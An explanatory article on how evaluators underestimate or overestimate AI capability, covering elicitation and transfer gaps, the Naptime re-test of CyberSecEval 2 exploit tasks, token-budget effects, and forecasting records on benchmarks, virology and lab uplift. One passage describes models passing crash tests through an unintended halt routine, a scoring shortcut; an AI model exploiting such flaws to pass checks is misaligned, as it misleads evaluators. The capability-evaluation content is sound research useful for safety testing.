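# Underestimating how far AI systems generalise to unanticipated settings

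## What does underestimating generalisation mean?

Generalisation is an AI system's ability to perform well on cases that differ from those in its training. People underestimate it when they expect a system to do worse in a new setting than it does. The mistake matters most shortly before a company releases a system or gives it more freedom to act, because evaluators must then judge what the system could do in settings where nobody has tried it, relying almost entirely on tests. Underestimating the system can lead the company to skip precautions it needed, though overestimating it is also harmful if the company trusts it with work it will do badly.

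In April 2024 Meta researchers published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for the security skills of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In some of its tasks, a model must attack a small program through a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on these tasks, and most models scored 0. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) concluded that language models "have a ways to go" on such challenges and were unlikely to disrupt real attack and defence "in their present states".

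That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested the same model on the same tasks. The original prompt had given the model a whole source file and required a bare answer, without reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built Naptime, a system that gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. The model had up to 16 steps in which to run an input, see the result and correct an attempt that had nearly worked. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. Repetition alone does not explain the change, because twenty attempts with the original prompt raised the score only to 0.20.

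The first verdict was badly wrong about the benchmark tasks, though it held up better as a claim about real security work. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers. Much of that job is finding where in a large system to look, whereas every benchmark program contained a flaw and an obvious entry point.

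### The basic terms

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, or word fragment, across an enormous body of text, then train it further on questions, instructions and tasks. The training distribution is the range of all this material, weighted by how often each kind appears. A task or input is out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from that material. Outsiders can rarely inspect a large commercial model's training data, so calling something out-of-distribution is often an educated guess.

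An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the word has no widely accepted definition, and the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that the system works with little or no human oversight. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, or scaffold by many researchers; Naptime is an example. Because the harness controls what text reaches the model and what happens to its output, a result for the bare model may not hold for an agent built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this argument against safety tests that only ask a model questions.

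A system's capability is what it can do when it is well equipped and tries, while its tendency is what it ordinarily does. A model that declines to write a phishing email may still be able to write one, so a tester who records only the refusal has measured the model's tendency. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to distinguish failures caused by a missing capability from those that occur even though the model has the capability.

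Elicitation means drawing out a system's best performance. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompting the model to plan, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing among several candidate answers, improving the harness, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers can also raise the token budget, which limits how much text a system may read and write on one task.

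### Unfamiliar to the model, or unforeseen by the tester

An unanticipated setting is a task or environment that the evaluators did not foresee. It is tempting to read this as "unlike the training data", but the two come apart, and all four combinations occur:

- A setting can resemble the training data and be foreseen. A tester puts competition mathematics on a benchmark, and similar problems with worked solutions fill the web.
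- It can differ from the training data and be foreseen. Lewis and Mitchell, in a study that Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss, gave models letter-sequence puzzles in an alphabet that they had deliberately shuffled.
- It can resemble the training data and be unforeseen. Some of the CyberSecEval 2 programs had an easy way to fail that their makers had not intended.
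- It can differ from the training data and be unforeseen. A possible example comes from Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*: a system might discover a type of security flaw that no human has identified, so that neither a training example nor a test for it could exist.

In one group of CyberSecEval 2 tasks, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. Glazunov and Brand noticed that a number of the programs contained a small routine for decoding characters, which deliberately halted the program whenever it met a character outside its list. The scoring counted any crash, so a model could pass in an unintended way by including one such character in the input. When they removed the halt and ran the tests again, GPT-4 Turbo's score with twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Such routines are common in published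 code, so the shortcut was probably familiar to the models, even though it surprised the people who built the tasks. A tester who assumes that a model will not manage something because the tester never thought of it is confusing what they failed to foresee with what the training data lacks.

### Splitting the error into two gaps

Suppose that a tester measures a score S and takes it as the estimate of how a system will do somewhere else. Let E be the best score that the system could achieve on the same tasks, and A its actual performance in the new setting, with all three on one scale. Then

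A − S = (E − S) + (A − E)

The left side is the error, which is positive when the estimate was too low. E − S is the elicitation gap, or how much better the system could have done on the test's own tasks. It cannot be negative, leaving aside luck and faulty scoring. A − E is the transfer gap, the difference the new setting makes, and it can be positive or negative.

Two invented examples show how the terms combine. In the first, an agent scores S = 20 on a set of office tasks, could have scored E = 35 with a better harness, and reaches A = 50 in a real office. The estimate was 30 points too low, with 15 points from the elicitation gap and 15 from the transfer gap. Perfect elicitation would have halved the error. In the second, S = 60, E = 65 and A = 40. The elicitation gap is 5 and the transfer gap is −25, so the estimate was 20 points too high. Perfect elicitation would have raised the score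 to 65 and the error to 25 points. Correcting every score upwards, on the grounds that tests under-record ability, will therefore make some estimates worse.

For the 2024 case, the formula gives GPT-4 Turbo an elicitation gap on the buffer overflow tasks of at least 66 points out of 100 with a single attempt and 95 with ten. Nobody measured A for real software, but Glazunov and Brand's remarks about real security work suggest a transfer gap well below zero. Naptime's results therefore don't show whether 5 out of 100 was too low an estimate of the model's use to a real attacker.

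The transfer gap can go in either direction. Evaluators often rely on proxy tasks, which stand in for real tasks that are too dangerous or costly to run. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a proxy may be too narrow, and that a system with fewer constraints may find approaches nobody tested, which raises A. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some weaknesses, such as reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real-world use.

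In practice, nobody observes E directly. Testers know only the best score obtained so far, which a better harness may later raise. The boundary between the two gaps also depends on what a benchmark is meant to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token budget that stops an agent too early. If the benchmark is meant to measure a general capacity for cyberattack, the limit makes the score wrong, which corresponds to an elicitation gap. The score is right if the benchmark is meant to measure one model with one harness and one budget, and it misleads only when someone applies it to a setting with a larger budget.

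### Why a success proves more than a failure

When a system completes a task, this shows that it can complete that task under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart call such results lower bounds on capability. Failures don't establish an upper bound, because testers have no known way to confirm that they have found the best prompt, tools or training. Gwern (2020), an independent writer, told users of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reported that most of the time when GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

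One such repair concerned nonsense questions, which GPT-3 tended to answer as if they made sense. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI put a short introduction with two examples before the conversation, telling the model to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that this worked surprisingly well. But when Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, ran a variant that also allowed "I don't know", GPT-3 sometimes dismissed meaningful questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. The original failure therefore did not prove that GPT-3 was unable to tell sense from nonsense, though the repair did not prove that it could do so reliably.

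Cognitive scientists describe the problem by distinguishing competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (what a subject does on a given occasion). Millière and Rathkopf apply this distinction to language models and identify three causes of failure other than inability. First, a test may add an irrelevant demand. For example, some models do worse when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English than when researchers check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Second, a test may allow too little computation. Third, one process inside the model may interfere with another that would have produced the right answer. Other possible causes, listed in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), are chance, ambiguous wording and faults in the software that reads the answers. That paper treats a single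 failed item as an observation that still lacks a diagnosis.

In a 2025 dispute, researchers offered several of these explanations for the same results. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and the team concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

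One of the puzzles was River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under a rule about who may be left with whom. The Apple team added pairs but kept the boat at three seats. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a three-seat puzzle has no solution beyond five pairs, so we can't learn anything about the models from their failures beyond that size. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that Apple hadn't tested, handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It did worst with four and five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work.

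The failures on Tower of Hanoi are harder to explain away. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen, and the models had to write out every move. The length of the answer explains at most part of the failures. In preliminary tests for *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), several models, including one that Apple had used, solved fifteen disks with very high accuracy when the prompt asked for a short program that prints the moves. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for the moves a few at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks.

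Small errors also add up over many moves. A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has about a 36% chance of solving a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error, and almost no chance with twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. They discarded overlong or badly formatted replies and accepted a move only once it led every alternative by three votes. If each vote is right with probability p, errors are independent and there is one rival answer, the wrong move wins with probability (1 − p)³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³). For p = 0.999 that is about one in a billion, so a million moves in a row would probably all be correct. The system solved twenty disks without an error. Its prompt supplied the strategy, however, so the result shows that the model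 and harness together can execute a plan, but not whether the model could have devised and followed one alone.

Successes also need careful interpretation, because a success shows only that one system, with one harness, did one task under the conditions of the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that completing a single test does not establish a general capacity, just as failing it does not rule the capacity out. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who cheats. The nearest equivalent for a language model is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in its training data. Luck can also raise a score. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.20 with Meta's original prompt consisted entirely of half-marks for inputs whose length fell within the right four-byte range.

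A failed test is stronger evidence that a system lacks a capability when a system with that capability would probably have passed. Failure across many varied, well-equipped attempts is therefore good evidence, while failure on one bare prompt is weak evidence. So anyone who argues that a system is safe because it cannot do something harmful has to show how hard the testers tried to get it to do so.

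### Existing systems and future ones

Anyone with access to an existing system can correct a misjudgement by testing it again, as Glazunov and Brand did, but nobody can check a forecast this way before the system is built. Meta limited its verdict to the models of 2024 with the phrase "in their present states". Two years later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working components of an attack and combine these into complete attacks. Someone who had used the 2024 scores to predict performance in 2026 would also have been wrong, and better tools for GPT-4 Turbo would have removed only part of that error. If A′ is the later system's performance in the new setting, the error A′ − S contains a third term, A′ − A, for the change of system.

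Testers who want to forecast that term usually look for precursors, which are milder abilities they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that this order isn't guaranteed, because a single improvement in training could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together. A better harness can have a similar effect on a model already in use, but then the surprise comes from the elicitation gap, since the model itself hasn't changed. GPT-4 Turbo could already have achieved the score of 1.00 in April 2024, two months before Naptime's results appeared.

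## Do people guess too low about AI abilities?

Researchers test whether people guess too low by comparing predictions recorded in advance with what later happened. Most predictions checked so far concern benchmark scores, when systems would reach some level, or the effects of AI on people's work. Only predictions about existing systems directly test whether people underestimate generalisation, because a forecast about future systems can also be wrong about how fast companies build better ones (the term A′ − A in the previous section).

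### Benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) for a tournament on existential risk. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Three of these were about the best scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that models later achieved, while experts in the field had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

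A general pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because participants guessed too high about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the rule either.

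The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its standing panel, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, though a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by then. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

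The 2026 forecast was certainly too low, because the institute will count the 33% when it settles the question, but it is harder to say by how much. A reader commented below the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute posed the question, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast of 14% corresponds to about two solved problems. With so few problems, five successes are compatible with an underlying success rate from about 15% to 58%.

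A survey by the AI Digest provides a better check because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew which would produce surprises. Around the start of 2025, it collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The results below come from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.

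| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to Python software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple office work on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
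| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The outcome exceeded the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, but two of those margins were tiny. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts were between six and seven points too low on average. This mild lean towards guessing low could easily be chance, since a fair coin lands heads at least four times in five tosses 19% of the time. The forecast ranges were also about as wide as they should have been.

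The reasons forecasters gave make the individual misses harder to interpret. On Cybench, some expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a high score would suggest that a model was dangerous. Their error was therefore partly about what companies would disclose. The median forecast on FrontierMath was nearly perfect, probably in part because two errors cancelled out. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of forecasts made before that announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median of later ones was about 10% above it.

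Forecasts based on trend lines have also been too low. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' time horizon on security tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth and the second 5.9-fold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

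The revisions to AISI's curve show how unstable a trend can be when it is based on a few models and a small set of tasks. Only six of the tasks take human experts eight hours or more, and both new models solved nearly all of them, even under a token budget that AISI knows is restrictive. The revisions don't show a failed forecast, because AISI states that its curve "is not a future prediction".

### Dates

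In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts had given it 8.6%.

A second case is the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. The median prediction was after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity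 risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

This error was partly about models that already existed. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, by SecureBio, the biosecurity group that worked with the institute on the test, reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already beat the median expert virologist. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than 75% of the virologists, and o3 did better than 94%. When respondents gave estimates several years away, they did not know that a model already on general sale stood at the 75th percentile. They had misjudged how well existing models would generalise to a test whose results they hadn't seen.

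However, the date forecasts that have already failed are mostly those that were too cautious. If someone predicts that AI will gain an ability in 2031, its arrival in any earlier year would prove the date too late, but nothing can prove the date too early until 2031 has passed. A collection of failed forecasts made today therefore leaves out the bold ones that will fail later.

### Effects on people's work

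The clearest overestimate comes from a randomised trial by METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers. They listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

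The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while experts in machine learning had predicted a cut of 38% and economists 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Earlier experiments gave some grounds for optimism. Becker and colleagues cite two that found time savings of 56% and 21% on artificial tasks. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of training data. The projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers knew them intimately. Anyone who applied the earlier results to this setting overlooked a transfer gap that was probably negative. The human baseline also changed, since people who know a project well need less help.

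In August 2025 METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI presumably helps most on those tasks.

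Like METR's programmers, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research, overestimated the speed-up from AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, later said that its figure for early 2025, set before METR's trial appeared, was too high. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The project had therefore misjudged systems that already existed, and the error affected everything it projected from that starting point.

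Estimates of the speed-up still vary widely. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure in July to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him, and Becker and colleagues had already warned that AI can make code longer without making it do more.

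Forecasters also overestimated how much language models would help novices in a biology study. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters made predictions before they knew the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group would complete all three core tasks. The actual shares were 6.6% and 5.2%.

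Those percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the forecasters expected, which would have meant about 21 successes in the model group. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. They overestimated novices without a model by more than 20 points, so a good part of their error was about the novices' abilities rather than the model's.

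Some real-world forecasts were too low. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected barely half the revenue that the three companies reached. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate of how much models can help people without expertise. However, the rating is a company's judgement about its models, whereas Active Site counted completed laboratory tasks. Active Site also used models older than GPT-5.2, on which Epoch AI bases its view.

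### Guesses about existing systems

Most of the underestimates above concern future systems. Participants in the 2022 tournament, the LiveCodeBench panel and the AI Digest survey had to judge both what models could do and how quickly companies would improve them. Their low guesses could come from underrating the pace of progress, underrating how a given model generalises, or both.

In the five cases where people judged systems that already existed, they guessed too high about as often as too low. They guessed too low on the virology test and in Meta's 2024 verdict on GPT-4 Turbo, and too high in METR's first trial, the starting figure in *AI 2027* and the case of the novices in the laboratory.

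People guessed too low where the model answered questions alone, and too high where a person had to get useful work out of it. The two trials measured a person and a model together, and either can limit the result. Only 44% of METR's programmers had used Cursor before, and Becker and colleagues say that better prompting or a better harness might have made them faster. Active Site's novices had minimal instructions, and a novice who doesn't know what to ask may get less from a model than it could provide. The joint result is the relevant one for a company worried about novices misusing a chatbot, but it is much less informative about an agent that works alone.

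The trials don't refute the idea that people underrate models, but they are evidence against the simpler view that high test scores translate directly into large effects on work. Forecasters who relied on that view were wrong by wide margins.

### Can surprises prove a general bias?

A list of AI abilities that nobody expected is weak evidence that people guess too low, because upward surprises get announcements and headlines, while a model that does slightly worse than expected gets neither. Suppose forecasters have no bias, and 20 of their 40 forecasts turn out too low and 20 too high. If people write about 80% of the forecasts that were too low and 20% of those that were too high, a reader will find 16 underestimates and 4 overestimates and conclude that forecasters are far too cautious.

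This is why the AI Digest survey deserves more weight than the more dramatic cases, although its organisers still had to choose their questions. Its respondents were unusually bullish about AI, and their forecasts were close on most benchmarks. The experts surveyed in 2022 also answered questions that others had fixed in advance, but their forecasts were not close. Expectations may have caught up with the pace of progress since then, or the AI Digest survey may have reached people who already expected more. The later miss on LiveCodeBench Pro fits the second explanation better.

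Selection can also make AI tools look less capable than they are. In METR's second trial, programmers held back the tasks they wanted AI for, which removed likely successes from the data. A reader who took the trial's figures at face value would therefore underestimate the tools.

Benchmarks also attract effort that most tasks don't. Companies often lead their announcements with SWE-bench Verified scores, and some employ people to raise them. Progress on a well-known benchmark may therefore be faster than progress on work that nobody measures, and forecasters who don't anticipate this have underestimated the training effort rather than the breadth of the model's ability. This argument doesn't always improve forecasts, though. Several respondents to the AI Digest survey relied on it for SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark on which the median forecast was too high.

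The percentage scale may explain some of that contrast. A forecast of 14% can be at most 14 points too high but up to 86 points too low, while a forecast of 88% has far more room to be too high. New benchmarks usually start with scores near zero because their makers choose problems that current models fail. Large misses on new benchmarks therefore tend to be underestimates, even if forecasters are equally likely to err in either direction.

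The four AI results in the 2022 tournament are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. But the same advance in language models drove all of them, so anyone who didn't foresee it was likely to guess too low on every question. The participants' forecasts were also less independent because they had spent the tournament trying to persuade one another.

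Forecasters also tend to adjust their forecasts to the latest surprise, as they did on FrontierMath after o3. After Parry and colleagues told their forecasters how few novices had succeeded, most lowered their expectations. The median forecast for a repeat of the trial fell to 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, compared with a first forecast of 27% for models of mid-2025. The new forecasts could prove too low if models keep improving as fast as they have on benchmarks. Forecasters who react this strongly will guess too high after some results and too low after others, so a count of their errors will depend on which surprise came last.

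## Why do tests record less than a system can do?

A benchmark score used to check a forecast can understate what the model can do. The tester may have stopped the model early, left out a tool, worded the task badly or counted a refusal as a failure. Each of these mistakes widens the elicitation gap (E − S), because the model could have done better on the same tasks. A grader that rejects correct answers also lowers the score.

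Researchers have measured the effect of token budgets best, since a tester can raise the budget and leave everything else alone.

### Small token budgets

Testers limit how many tokens an agent may use so that tests stay affordable and comparable. For a long time this did little harm. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that many older models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger token budget mostly added cost. But in March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

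*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work beyond cybersecurity. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. The AISI team ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They also reanalysed AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the study to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark covered all 12 models.

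On the five main benchmarks, the team raised the budget to between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, they also used context compaction. Whenever the record of the model's work passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary the model wrote. The model could also submit up to 999 answers to a task instead of one. The feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right in half of the attempts, and only that the harness had saved it in the other half. The harness ended an attempt once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

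The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published budget and the study's budget. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the largest.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
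| TerminalBench (jobs on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise, with a spread of 10 or 11 points either way. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so its gain amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

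Token budgets seem to make little difference on the two software benchmarks, but AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25% (AISI doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase). Both findings can be right, because published tests of the same benchmark use very different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that budgets range from about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and about 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. A test at the bottom of the range misses most of the gain that a test at the top captures almost in full. Readers often can't tell how large a test's budget was, since 42 of the 61 published sources that the team checked didn't give it.

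In cybersecurity, the gains continued at much larger token budgets. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. In the 71-task set that McFadyen and colleagues used, 8% would be about six tasks.

A few long tasks can have a large effect on the time horizon. AISI estimates that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the frontier 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in this horizon is also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would double every 2.9 months at the higher one.

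The 14-hour estimate is much less reliable than the 2-hour one because it extends the fitted curve past the longest task in the suite, which takes a human expert 12 hours. AISI had earlier kept the lower cap partly because, without a cap, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent had needed for the same task, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Agents also need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, even in the successful attempt that used the fewest.

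AISI describes the relationship between human time and tokens as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, but doesn't say which of the two the exponent applies to. At an exponent of 1.0, the number of tokens is proportional to human time on either reading. At 0.7, a task 60 times as long would need about 18 times as many tokens if the exponent applies to human time, and about 350 times as many if it applies to tokens. AISI's rough figures (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task) fit the second reading better.

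Suppose a hypothetical agent uses 20,000 tokens for each minute a human expert would need, and has the skill to complete tasks that would take the expert up to 12 hours. A ten-minute task then requires 200,000 tokens, a one-hour task 1.2 million, a four-hour task 4.8 million and a twelve-hour task 14.4 million. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the agent completes the ten-minute and one-hour tasks but runs out of tokens on the other two. With a cap of 10 million, it also completes the four-hour task, and with a cap of 50 million, it completes all four.

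An agent that needs r tokens per human minute and has a cap of C tokens can finish tasks of up to C/r minutes, which is 125 minutes at the lowest cap in this example. Every longer task counts as a failure, however skilled the agent is. A tester who reads only the scores can't tell this agent from one that loses track of the task after two hours.

Real agents follow this rule loosely. The frontier horizon grew about sevenfold when AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, so either the tokens needed grow faster than the length of the task, or agents also fail long tasks for other reasons. The number of tokens needed per minute of human work also varies. Claude Mythos Preview needed no more than 2.5 million tokens for any of AISI's six longest tasks. But a token cap can still determine whether a model succeeds. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company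 network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The same reasoning helps explain why scores rise smoothly with the budget. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful attempts at any one task use similar numbers of tokens. Each task therefore goes from rarely solved to usually solved within a narrow range of budgets. That range differs from task to task, so the average over many tasks rises by about the same number of points with each doubling of the budget. To illustrate what this could mean for safety, AISI imagines a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That increase in budget is 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points.

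Many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt when a task takes a large minimum number of tokens. If a task needs about 15 million tokens, ten attempts of 1.5 million each will probably all fail. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of questions solved rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, where each question is self-contained and starting over loses little. It rose by less than three percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

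Large budgets are expensive mainly because testers have to run many tasks several times. An attempt with AISI's cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full test of 107 tasks with five attempts each, which would cost roughly $5,000 per model at that average.

### When more tokens don't help

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. A model giving medical advice in a test has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues add that their harness or the model that graded the answers could be at fault.

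On HealthBench, however, repeated submissions raised the share of conversations with a good score by 14 points, mostly within three submissions. The study counted the best answer the model submitted, but models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They could produce the better answer but not reliably recognise it, so a patient who saw only the last answer would not have benefited from the repeated submissions.

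Some of the study's gains depend on feedback that may not be available in ordinary use. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Someone with a new question wouldn't know which answers were right. In cybersecurity the feedback is more realistic, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

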